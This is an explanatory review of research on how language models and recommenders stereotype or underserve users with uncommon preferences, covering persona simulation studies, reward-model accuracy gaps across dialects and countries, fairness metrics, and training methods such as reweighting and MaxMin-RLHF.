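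The variance ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers within a group divided by that of the real answers. A ratio of 0.5 means the model's answers vary half as much as people's do.

A permutation test checks whether the answers move towards the person's own group or just towards the middle. The researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the homogenization rate each time. If the real rate was higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, they concluded that the group mattered.

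The dialogue figures in the table are averages for the two topics.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
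| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised accuracy by 0.03 to 0.27 for five of the seven models. The same five passed the permutation test for all six attributes. With profiles, the variance ratio was below 1 for every model except QwQ-32B, and was 0.55 for GPT-5.1. Dialogue lowered the homogenization rate in all seven models. Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve the average by replacing individuals with group prototypes, and that dialogue partly reverses this.

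### What the homogenization rate can't show

Two people with the same six attributes have the same profile, so a model that reads it can't distinguish them. Its answers stereotype people in the broad sense, but the profile contains no evidence about the individual beyond those attributes, so the experiment can't show that profiles make models ignore such evidence.

A high homogenization rate can also come from good estimation because, as with partial pooling, the best estimate under uncertainty is closer to the group average than most people are. A program that predicted the centroid for everyone would have a rate of nearly 100%. Giving each person the answers of a random group member would lower the rate to 50% but make the predictions worse. In the earlier example, predicting Ben's answers for Ana gives a correlation of 0.71 instead of 0.95. A program that reproduced everyone's answers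 perfectly would have a rate of 0%, because the two distances would be equal. The human baseline of 50% is therefore not a target for an accurate model.

The permutation test doesn't solve this problem, because a model that used the profiles correctly would pass it too. The test also gives little indication of the size of the effect. GPT-5.1's rate was on average 5.4 standard deviations above the rates with shuffled labels. If the results for the 1,000 people vary roughly independently, that is a difference of about seven or eight percentage points. On this estimate, the rate would still be about 73% with random labels, which means that much of it would reflect closeness to a middle that the groups share.

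Other results in the study are better evidence of stereotyping. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate when it had a profile, yet for 69.4% of people its answers were closer to the centroid than the person's own answers were, which accurate estimation can't explain. Zhong and colleagues also compared the differences between groups in the models' answers with the real differences. Four models exaggerated them by 40% to 77%, which a good estimate based on the profile should not do. GPT-5.1 slightly understated them, despite its high homogenization rate.

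### Did dialogue restore individuality?

The dialogues don't provide real evidence about individuals either. In one example, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks which short courses would raise his pay fastest. His age, job and country come from the survey, but GPT-5 invented the question. Invented details like this could move a model's answers away from the centroid without moving them towards the real respondent's.

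The accuracy results suggest that this is what happened. Six of the seven models were less accurate with a dialogue than with a profile, and four, including GPT-5.1, were less accurate with a dialogue than with no information at all.

The other measures don't clearly support a return of individuality. In six of the seven models, the variance ratio was lower with dialogue than with a profile, so answers for people in the same group varied less. In five models, the average distance from the centroid, compared with the person's own distance, also fell further. For those five, the lower homogenization rate suggests the answers moved away from the centroid, but the average distance suggests they moved closer.

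The prompts also differed. The model was instructed to act as a chatbot giving personalised responses when it had a profile, but to adopt the user's perspective ("Assume you are me") when it had a dialogue. These instructions may explain some of the difference in results.

Zhong and colleagues also shortened the career dialogues. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 85% after one turn, 81% after three and 24% after all five. Because the first turn contained 71% of the demographic keywords, the researchers suggest that the later drop came from accumulated individual context. But GPT-5 had written that context, so the drop can't show that the model learned more about the respondent.

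They repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM, which do contain individual evidence. Three of the four models gave answers further from the centroids after the conversations than after profiles. This test measured only distance from the centroid, so it doesn't establish that the answers were closer to the users' own values.

In a small extra test, GPT-5.1 received a profile and a few statements based on the respondent's real survey answers, for example, that the user strongly values family. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the statements acted as further clues to the group. The statements may also have made the predictions more accurate, and the homogenization rate can't show which explanation is right.

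### Swapping in another person's history

A stronger test would take people who have each made many choices, show the model some of each person's choices, and have it predict the rest. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) applies this design to 6,276 members of a survey panel, using their answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones.

One test would have the model predict a person's choices with no history, with the person's own history, and with the history of another member of their group. Suppose it gets 60% right with no history and 70% with the person's own. If it gets 69% right with the other member's history, nearly all the gain came from information that fits either person. If it gets only 61%, most of the gain depended on having the right person's history. The comparison is most informative for people who differ from their group,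 because the group's usual choice is wrong for them.

Researchers need to choose the replacement history carefully. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task in which a model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories after seeing six earlier articles from the same user's history.

| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
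| Other users' articles, matched by category and text | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, with a model trained to work without one | 77.1% |

Using the user's own history instead of a random user's seems to add 10.1 points. But the random history was worse than none, probably because it misled the model about the likely topics, and the gain over a model trained without histories was only 2.3 points. When the researchers replaced the articles with their category labels, the user's own history still beat a random one by 8.7 points, so most of the original gap could come from topics alone.

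The advantage also depended on whether the model had seen the user in training. In a separate experiment, the advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's was 3.2 points if the model had trained on the original user, and 0.65 points if it had not. The second figure had a 95% range of −1.1 to 2.2, so there may have been no advantage for users the model had not seen.

A swap between members of the same demographic group could have the same problem, since two 60-year-old women may write about different subjects. A complete test would therefore need one replacement from the same group and another that covers the same subjects, and it would use people who were not in the training data.

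The choice of score also affects how much a user's own history appears to matter. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested histories on six tasks, including predicting product ratings and writing headlines. On a quality scale where the user's own history scored 100, other people's records on similar subjects scored 99.1 and another person's whole history scored 98.0. The paper also measured how much each history increased the log-probability of the user's real answer. The increase was 0.041 per token with the user's own records, 0.024 with the matched records and 0.005 with the other person's history. The matched records thus kept about 59% of the benefit, and the other person's history kept about 12%. The quality scale showed much less of this loss, probably because its scores also reflected what the model could do without any history.

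### Demographic labels that work as name tags

A model can also seem to have learned about groups when it has memorised individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict how 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Some versions received each rater's age, gender, race and education, while others received an ID number.

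For raters whose other ratings were in the training data, demographic details improved the predictions, and the rater's ID number improved them much more. For new raters, neither made much difference. Most of the benefit of demographic details came from raters with a unique combination of ethnicity, gender, age and education. If only one rater was a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, those details identified her as well as an ID number would. For combinations that many raters shared, the details gave no consistent benefit.

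*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found the opposite in another dataset. Demographic details improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%, or by 22% when combined with the raters' survey answers. Adding ID numbers to the demographic details made the predictions worse. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in the datasets and types of model may explain the conflict. An ID number, for instance, is useful only if the model has seen enough ratings from that person.

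### Predicting a person's values

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the stronger test. The researchers turned answers to the World Values Survey into statements such as "I feel very secure these days." For each of 800 people, a model read up to 200 statements the person had chosen and predicted the person's choices on 39 other questions. The researchers repeated this with three different sets of held-out questions.

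| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographic details only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among people with similar statements | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on other people's answers | 74.7% |

The person's own statements helped GPT-4o more than demographic details did. Even with them, it did slightly worse than a method that gave everyone the most common answer. The last two rows show that the statements contained much more useful information than GPT-4o extracted. The method based on similar people still relies on a group, but it chooses the group by what people said rather than by age or country.

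In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave models even more information. They supplied a language model with each person's answers to more than 500 questions and instructed it to answer as that person, then compared these "digital twins" with the real people in 19 new studies. Accuracy, measured as 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, was 0.748 when the model had all the answers, 0.746 when it had only demographic details and 0.734 when it had no personal information.

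The individual answers did help predict which people would give higher answers than others. For each question, Peng and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people. It was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for the demographic ones. To show how correlation can improve while average error stays the same, they use the example of two people who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both gives an average error of 1, and so does predicting 3 and 5, but only the second prediction puts the two people in the right order.

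According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), twins built from the same dataset were more predictable from a few profile variables than the real people were. This could be stereotyping, but even good estimates would be more predictable than people, because they leave out some of the chance variation in people's answers.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) got much better results from surveys and two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The revised study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict answers to a separate set of survey questions.

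| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always give the same answer twice, so 79.5% is a more realistic benchmark than 100%. Demographic details closed about 5% of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and this benchmark, while the interview and survey together closed about 67%.

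Park and colleagues also checked whether each simulation agreed more often with the real person or with a prediction based on demographic details. Simulations based on a short paragraph the person had written agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points. Simulations based on the interview and survey agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 points. This comparison is stronger evidence than distance from a centroid because it measures agreement with the person directly.

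The two studies' results probably differ partly because they asked about different things. Park and colleagues' interviews covered people's lives and opinions. After the researchers removed overlapping questions, the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. Peng and colleagues tested reactions to new situations that the original answers often didn't cover. In the Park study, too, the extra information did not improve predictions of choices in economic games with real money. The studies mainly used different models, but Peng and colleagues also tried newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro, and performance remained modest.

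Park and colleagues compared five kinds of input, but none was another participant's interview. Some of the interviews' 12-point gain over demographic details could therefore come from features that similar people share, such as a religious upbringing or a long period of unemployment. Repeating the predictions with an interview from someone who has the same demographic profile and a similar life story would show how much of the gain depends on the individual.

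## Why accuracy is lower for users with uncommon preferences

A model that learns from each person's own history can still predict some people's preferences much better than others'. Its predictions are more accurate from the start for people with common preferences, because its first guess is what most people want.

In the earlier example, 90 out of 100 people want a brief answer and 10 want a detailed one, and a single Bradley-Terry model scores the brief answer about 2.2 points higher. A chatbot that always picks the higher-scoring answer therefore gives all of the 90 the answer they want, and none of the 10.

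### How much evidence the minority has to provide

Suppose the chatbot also has a record of whether each person chose long articles or summaries. People who want detailed answers choose the long article 70% of the time, and everyone else 30% of the time. The odds that someone wants detail start at 1 to 9. Each long article they chose multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each summary divides them by the same amount.

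| Long articles in a row | Probability that the person wants detail | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Brief |
| 1 | 21% | Brief |
| 2 | 38% | Brief |
| 3 | 59% | Detailed |

The prediction is correct from the start for users in the majority, but for a user in the minority it changes only after they have chosen three more long articles than summaries. Only 34% of minority users would choose the long article all three times in their first three choices, so the prediction is still wrong for most of them at that point.

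| Past choices | Right for the minority | Right for the majority | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 34% | 97% | 91% |
| 5 | 53% | 97% | 93% |
| 10 | 65% | 99% | 96% |
| 20 | 89% | 99% | 98% |

No other rule based on the same record would be right more often overall than the model's. A rule that ignored how common each preference is, and followed whichever kind of article a person had chosen more often, would be right for 84% of users in each group after five choices. That is 31 points higher than the model's accuracy for the minority and 13 points lower for the majority, so overall accuracy would fall from 93% to 84%.

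### Why training can widen the gap

The example assumes that the model already has the right figures for what a long article reveals about a person. A real model has to learn these figures from data that come mostly from the majority. Training also minimises the average error. If a change to the model lowers the loss by 0.01 for each of the 90 people in the majority and raises it by 0.05 for each of the 10 in the minority, the majority's total loss falls by 0.9 and the minority's rises by 0.5, so training favours the change. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (Li, 2023) makes the same point about recommenders, where excellent results for the majority can produce a good average even when results for the minority are bad.

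Giving the model a user's history doesn't necessarily close the accuracy gap. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that personalised reward models were 9 to 55 percentage points less accurate for simulated users with rare preferences than for other users. But *P-GenRM* (2026) found almost no gap when it tested its own personalised reward model on the real conversations in PRISM. It grouped users by their preferences, and the groups varied widely in size. Accuracy was 65.3% across all choices and 65.2% when every group counted equally. The second figure would have been clearly lower if the model had been much less accurate for the small groups.

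The simulated users had much more sharply divided tastes than most real people, which may explain part of the conflict. *P-GenRM* also defined its groups by clustering, so an unusual person inside a large cluster would not have been counted as a minority. The model was not especially accurate for the majority either, at 65%.

### Mainstream bias in recommenders

*Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) defines mainstream bias as a recommender's tendency to give better recommendations to people with mainstream tastes. The paper distinguishes this from popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items too often, which concerns the items rather than how well the system serves different people. Besides the effect of averaging, it attributes mainstream bias to the lack of close neighbours for users with uncommon tastes, which forces the recommender to rely on people who are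 not similar enough to them.

To measure the bias, researchers need a score for how mainstream each person is. A common score is the overlap between the genre shares of a person's plays and those of all plays on the service. Suppose that all plays are 60% pop, 30% rock and 10% ambient, while Ines's are 10% pop, 20% rock and 70% ambient. Adding the smaller share for each genre gives her an overlap of 10 + 20 + 10 = 40%. A listener with 50% pop, 40% rock and 10% ambient has an overlap of 90%.

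Whether a user's preferences count as uncommon depends on the group they are compared with. *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures* (2019) analysed about 53,000 users of the music platform Last.fm in 47 countries and found that the popular artists differed substantially from country to country. A user's tastes can therefore be common in their own country but uncommon worldwide.

In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019) used an overlap score to choose 3,000 Last.fm users: the 1,000 least mainstream, 1,000 around the middle and the 1,000 most mainstream. They converted each person's play counts to a scale from 0 to 1,000 and used four methods to predict how much the person would play other artists. The table shows the average error, so lower numbers are better.

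| Method | Least mainstream | Middle | Most mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages for the user and the artist | 43.0 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Similar users | 49.8 | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| Similar users, adjusted for averages | 46.6 | 37.6 | 43.3 |
| Matrix factorization | 38.5 | 30.6 | 37.3 |

Every method had significantly larger errors for the least mainstream listeners. However, these errors were only 3% to 8% larger than those for the most mainstream listeners, whose errors were also much larger than the middle group's. Accuracy therefore did not depend only on how common a person's taste was. Kowald and colleagues suggest that the middle group benefited from larger profiles, which contained 715 artists on average, compared with about 500 in the other two groups.

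Differences in the amount of data can produce a large gap in accuracy even between users with similar tastes. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that, on three Amazon shopping datasets, the 5% of users with the most interactions got much better recommendations than everyone else. Only 15% to 21% of users had ten or more interactions. In the example of the long articles, even ten choices were enough for only 65% of the minority. Someone with unusual tastes and a short record is therefore at a double disadvantage. Li and colleagues add that poor recommendations may drive such users away, leaving the system with even less data about tastes like theirs.

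### Some unusual tastes are easy to predict

In *Support the underground*, Kowald, Muellner and colleagues (2021) grouped more than 2,000 Last.fm users with non-mainstream tastes by the sound of their music. The four groups roughly corresponded to folk, hard rock, ambient and electronica. Kowald (2024), in *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reports that the ambient listeners got better recommendations on average than mainstream users did, while the hard-rock listeners got the worst.

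An average for all unusual listeners would have hidden this difference. Accuracy was higher in the groups that were more open to the music of the other groups. This makes sense for methods based on similar users, because an ambient fan who also plays some folk has something in common with many more people than a hard-rock fan who plays nothing else. But a correlation across four groups is weak evidence for this explanation. Know-Center's *algorithm generated music recommendations*, a summary from the first author's institute, also warns that the sample may not represent all Last.fm users or those of other services.

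### Gender, age and commercial services

Several studies compare demographic groups instead of tastes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) report in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* that women and older people got less accurate film and music recommendations. Kowald's research also found that recommendation algorithms could amplify popularity bias more for women.

These averages don't explain the gaps. Women might have less common tastes, leave shorter records or make up a smaller share of the data. Most users in MovieLens-1M are men, for instance, so men's ratings have more influence on what a model learns.

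The results also come from public datasets and standard algorithms, which may differ from the systems that companies run. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) tested Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music with simulated users whose tastes were more or less mainstream. It compared the popularity of the music each user had chosen with that of the music the service recommended. The largest reported increase, from 52.8 to 58.0 on Spotify's popularity score, was for the least mainstream users of YouTube Music and was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The study found no evidence of popularity bias for any group of users on the three services.

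This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that unusual listeners got accurate recommendations. If a service recommended obscure metal to a fan of equally obscure folk, the test would not detect the mistake. The users were also simulated, so they couldn't report whether they liked the music.

### Gaps in shared reward models

A shared reward model has no information about the person asking. If it works better for some groups, either the typical preferences it learned suit those groups better or it handles their language better.

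In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models are less accurate on text in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the US and Canada speak. They took 1,843 items from a standard test, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and used grammar and spelling rules to rewrite all three texts in this variety. All 17 reward models chose the better answer less often on the rewritten items. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was significant for 12 of the models.

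Some of the new errors were serious. One model correctly preferred a refusal when a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but it preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the same prompt left out "is".

The rewritten text is also the study's main weakness. In an earlier check, readers rated the output of the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the drop may come from odd spelling rather than dialect. All 17 models scored answers lower in the rewritten dialect than in the original. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, only six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, while nine scored African American Language higher. Those pairs had no prompts and no better or worse answers, so they could not test the drop in accuracy.

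*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared reward model from the OpenAssistant project for differences between countries, using PRISM participants' choices between chatbot answers.

| Country | Correct |
|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% |
| Chile | 54.5% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% |
| Australia | 59.6% |
| Canada | 60.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% |
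| South Africa | 64.1% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the model had almost no ability to predict the Mexican participants' choices. But the ranking of countries by accuracy doesn't fit a simple division between Western countries and others, and each test used only about 15% of a country's participants. Oh and colleagues left out the US and the UK because they considered those countries the majority, so the results can't show that the model is less accurate for these seven countries than for the majority.

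Training the model further on each country's own data raised average accuracy only from 58.6% to 62.1%. Even these country-specific models were right on just 27% of the choices that set a country's participants apart from the original model's preferences.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared ten cultures, each represented by a language. One large reward model was right 78.1% of the time for German and 67.6% for Arabic. The questions covered cultural knowledge and safety as well as values, and the wrong answers contained factual errors. The gap may therefore reflect a weaker grasp of Arabic or less knowledge, rather than a poorer match with what Arabic speakers prefer.

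*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measures how closely seven reward models match the opinions of groups of people. Each model scored the possible answers to survey questions, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with people's answers. The choice of model affected the match most. For all PRISM respondents together, the best model scored 0.93 and the worst 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match.

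The models tended to rank groups in a similar order. On a US opinion survey, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, and the models' answers were closest to those of people in the South with less formal education. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) but low for ethnic groups (0.30).

Comparing average scores can also be misleading. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tests fairness by collecting 2,000 abstracts from each of eight academic fields and requiring a reward model to give every field the same average score. But adding 10 points to every physics answer would raise the physics average by 10 points without changing which answer the model chooses for any physics question.

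### A rare preference and a small group are different things

Suppose 20 of the 100 people in the first example are over 60. Three of them want detailed answers, as do seven of the 80 younger people. A model that predicts that everyone wants brief answers is right for 85% of the older people and 91% of the younger ones.

An audit by age would show an accuracy gap of 6 points but miss the 100-point gap between people who want brief answers and people who want detailed ones. Seven of the ten people who get the wrong answer are in the age group with higher accuracy. A separate model for older users wouldn't help, because most of them want brief answers and the model would still predict that preference for all 20.

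In the dialect study, by contrast, the better answer stayed the same when the wording changed, so a rare preference can't explain the drop in accuracy. Researchers can separate the two causes in real data by comparing people from different groups whose preferences are equally common. If the accuracy gap disappears, the rarity of the preferences probably caused it. If it remains, the cause may be language, the amount of data or something else about how the system handles the group.

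*Whose Norms?* (2026) found that country explained more of the variation in people's judgements of social situations than age or gender did. But people disagreed most about situations set in their own country, which suggests that familiarity makes them notice more exceptions. A model that learned each country's majority view would capture the differences between countries but still be wrong for many people within each one.

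### Five ways to measure the gap

Preference support measures how common a person's preferences are. Zhao and colleagues calculate it by finding the share of other users who would choose the same answer for each of the person's choices, then averaging those shares.

| User | Preference support | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noor | 90% | 95% |
| Paul | 80% | 85% |
| Rosa | 70% | 85% |
| Sam | 40% | 75% |
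| Tess | 20% | 60% |

Average accuracy is 80%. The simplest way to see how accuracy varies between users is to calculate it for each group. If we split users into those with support above 50% and those with support below it, accuracy is 88% for the first three users and 67.5% for Sam and Tess. The lower figure is called worst-group accuracy. It shows how accurate the model is for the group it serves worst, but it depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff.

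The slope of accuracy on preference support needs no groups. It comes from fitting a straight line through the five points:

slope = sum of (support − mean support) × (accuracy − mean accuracy) / sum of (support − mean support)²

This gives a slope of 0.15/0.34, or about 0.44. A person with 10 points more support can expect about 4.4 points more accuracy. A slope of 0 would mean that accuracy has no straight-line relationship with how common someone's preferences are.

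The other two measures describe how unequal the accuracies are. The coefficient of variation is their standard deviation divided by their mean, here 0.118/0.80 ≈ 0.15. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average gap in accuracy between two users divided by twice the mean, here 0.128/1.6 = 0.08. That average counts each pair of users in both orders and includes each user paired with themselves.

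Neither of these two measures depends on who gets the poor predictions. If Noor and Tess swapped accuracies, both measures would stay the same, but the slope would change from 0.44 to −0.28. All three would fall to 0, the best possible score, if accuracy dropped to 60% for everyone, even though no user would benefit. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues report accuracy for both groups alongside the measures of inequality.

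Preference support is easy to calculate for simulated users because researchers can compute their opinion of every answer. Real people judge only a few answers, and seldom the same ones, so researchers have to estimate the rest. Li found that a recommender's accuracy for a person was a useful indicator of how mainstream that person was. Accuracy may be a good way to decide who needs more weight in training, but researchers can't use it to identify unusual users and then test for mainstream bias, because those users would have low accuracy by definition.

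### Small samples and missing labels

The five accuracies above could each come from a test of 20 choices, where 60% for Tess would mean 12 correct predictions. If the model's true accuracy were 80% for all five users, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points, and differences at least as large as those in the table would occur about 7% of the time. A coefficient of variation of 0.15 is therefore weak evidence of real inequality when each user has so few test choices.

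Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several uncertain results. Wang, Ma and colleagues note that a system can be fair by age and by gender separately but unfair to a combination of the two, so combinations are worth checking. But if a researcher divides 2,000 test choices evenly among 40 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, each has only 50 choices. Even if true accuracy is 80% in all of them, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be around 67%.

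A researcher would need roughly 1,600 choices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 4 points when accuracy is about 80%. Mire and colleagues could use fewer because they tested the same items in both dialects. A thousand choices from ten people are also less informative than one choice from each of a thousand people, because one unusual person can affect a hundred of the choices.

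Often nobody knows which group a user belongs to. Services may avoid collecting this information, and Mire and colleagues point out that most preference datasets contain little about the people who made the choices. Researchers can infer the group, but errors in assigning users to groups make the accuracy gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a model is right for 90% of one group and 70% of another of equal size, and a program assigns 80% of people in each group correctly. The measured accuracies would be 86% and 74%, a gap of 12 points instead of the true 20.

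This calculation assumes the mistakes are random. A program that infers groups from cues is more likely to misclassify people who don't fit the stereotype. The model may also predict these people's preferences least accurately. If so, the audit would assign some of the largest errors to the wrong group. Measures based on individual users avoid this problem, but they can't detect a harm that falls mainly on one demographic group.

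### When the same behaviour means different things

All these measures assume that the record of what people wanted is equally reliable for everyone, which is doubtful for implicit feedback. Mehrotra and colleagues examined this problem in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017).

Suppose a news site counts any visit longer than 30 seconds as satisfying. Among fast readers, 80% of satisfying visits and 20% of unsatisfying ones last that long. Among slow readers, the figures are 90% and 40%, because they need more time to tell that an article is no use to them. If 70% of visits in each group are satisfying, the site will record 62% satisfaction for fast readers and 75% for slow ones. It would appear to serve slow readers better, even though it satisfies both groups equally often.

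The same signal can also hide a real difference in satisfaction. If only 44% of visits satisfied the slow readers, the site would still record 62% for them, the same as for the other group. If the site then trained its recommender on long visits, the training data would include many articles that slow readers had struggled with and disliked.

A survey can correct the comparison. If the site asks a sample of readers in each group whether they were satisfied, it can estimate how often satisfying and unsatisfying visits last more than 30 seconds. Then

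true satisfaction = (share of long visits − share of unsatisfying visits that are long) / (share of satisfying visits that are long − share of unsatisfying visits that are long)

For the slow readers in the first case, this gives (0.75 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.70. The method needs group labels and honest answers, and it works poorly when satisfying and unsatisfying visits last about equally long. It is also safer for comparing groups than for interpreting one person's visits. If most slow readers on the site are older and the site discounts long visits by everyone over 60, it will wrongly discount long visits by an older person who reads quickly. The site could instead compare each visit with how long that person usually takes to read.

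Explicit choices are more comparable, but people don't always make the same choice twice, as Park and colleagues found in their interview study. If one group changed their minds more often than another, even the best possible model would predict that group's choices less accurately. Asking some people in each group the same questions twice would show how much of any gap in accuracy a better model could close.

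## Methods that raise accuracy for underrepresented users

A better model can close only the part of an accuracy gap that comes from how the model learns. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so the methods below either give more weight to errors for users with uncommon preferences or help the model learn more from the little data those users provide.

### Giving some users more weight

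Reweighting multiplies a user's part of the training loss by a chosen number. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 people want detailed answers, so the model starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a new person wants detail. Giving those ten people a weight of 4 raises the starting odds to 4 to 9. The model then predicts detail once a person has chosen long articles one more time than summaries, instead of three more times. After five choices, it is as accurate as the rule that ignores how common each preference is. Compared with the unweighted model, it is more accurate for the minority but less accurate for the majority and overall.

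A small weight may have no effect. With a weight of 1.3, a person would still need three more long articles, so every prediction would stay the same. Reweighting also can't serve both groups if the model has no information about individuals, because everyone gets brief answers when the weight is below 9 and detailed ones when it is above 9.

Unlike this version, the cost-sensitive method in Li's thesis doesn't require a list of who is in the minority. It trains a recommender once, measures the accuracy for each user, and gives more weight in a second round of training to users whose accuracy was low. But accuracy can also be low because a person chooses erratically or shares an account, and giving that person extra weight makes the model fit noise.

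### Training for the worst-off group

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a method that doesn't fix the weights in advance. It needs only a guess at the smallest group's share of the users. Training then minimises

worst-case loss = highest average loss under any reweighting of the data within distance r, where r = (1/smallest share − 1)²

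The distance is the average of (weight − 1)² over all the data. If the smallest group is 10% of users, the limit r is 81. Putting all the weight on ten people out of 100 gives each of them a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of 0, so the distance is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. This is within the limit, so the worst-case loss is at least the average loss of those ten people. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore lowers the upper bound on the average loss of any ten people.

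A distance limit of 81 is loose enough to also allow all the weight to fall on about 1.2% of users, so a few people with erratic choices could dominate training.

Hashimoto and colleagues also considered that users may leave when a model serves them poorly. If 1,000 people join each group in every round and the share who leave equals the error rate, a group's size settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate, which is 10,000 people at 10% and 2,500 at 40%. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Chance made one slightly smaller, ordinary training began to favour the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost disappeared from the data. Worst-case training prevented this decline. It also made minority users more satisfied in a text autocomplete test with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers.

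*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to chatbots. It proves that a chatbot trained on a single reward model serves a group less well than one trained on that group's own preferences could. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

Their method begins with several reward models. It assigns people to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own people and repeats both steps. Developers have to choose the number of groups but need no labels. They then train one chatbot to maximise

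minimum over groups of (average score from the group's reward model − β × distance from the starting chatbot)

In a small experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. A language model trained on a single reward model wrote very positive reviews but did not make them concise. The MaxMin version served both preferences better.

Everyone still gets the same chatbot, so the result is a compromise, and it doesn't depend on the size of the groups. If the chatbot in the earlier example could only alternate between brief and detailed answers, the method would result in each being given half the time. The share of people getting what they want would fall from 90% to 50%. A medium-length answer, if one exists, might suit both groups better.

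One group's reward model can give every answer a higher score without changing any of its predictions. That group would then look well off, and training would neglect it. The scores therefore need a common scale to identify the worst-off group. *MPO* (2025) also objects on practical grounds that training is unstable and that using several reward models takes a lot of compute.

### Learning shared traits from everyone

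A separate reward model for each group has to learn from that group's data alone. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment and found that MaxMin brought the minority's results close to the majority's only once the minority share reached about 20%.

Their alternative learns a set of traits from all the data and a set of weights for each group:

group's score for an answer = sum over traits of (group's weight for the trait × answer's score on the trait)

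In the paper's film review test, the majority scored reviews only on conciseness, while the minority gave conciseness a weight of 30% and positivity 70%. If the minority supplied 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the model could learn what makes a review concise from all 10,000 and use the minority's 100 mainly to learn how that group weights the two qualities. Training then follows the MaxMin objective.

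Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the total amount of data instead of the amount from the group itself, which would make the bound ten times smaller in this example. That looks too favourable, because a group's weights still have to be learned from its own choices. Without any of those choices, no amount of data from other people would reveal the group's weights.

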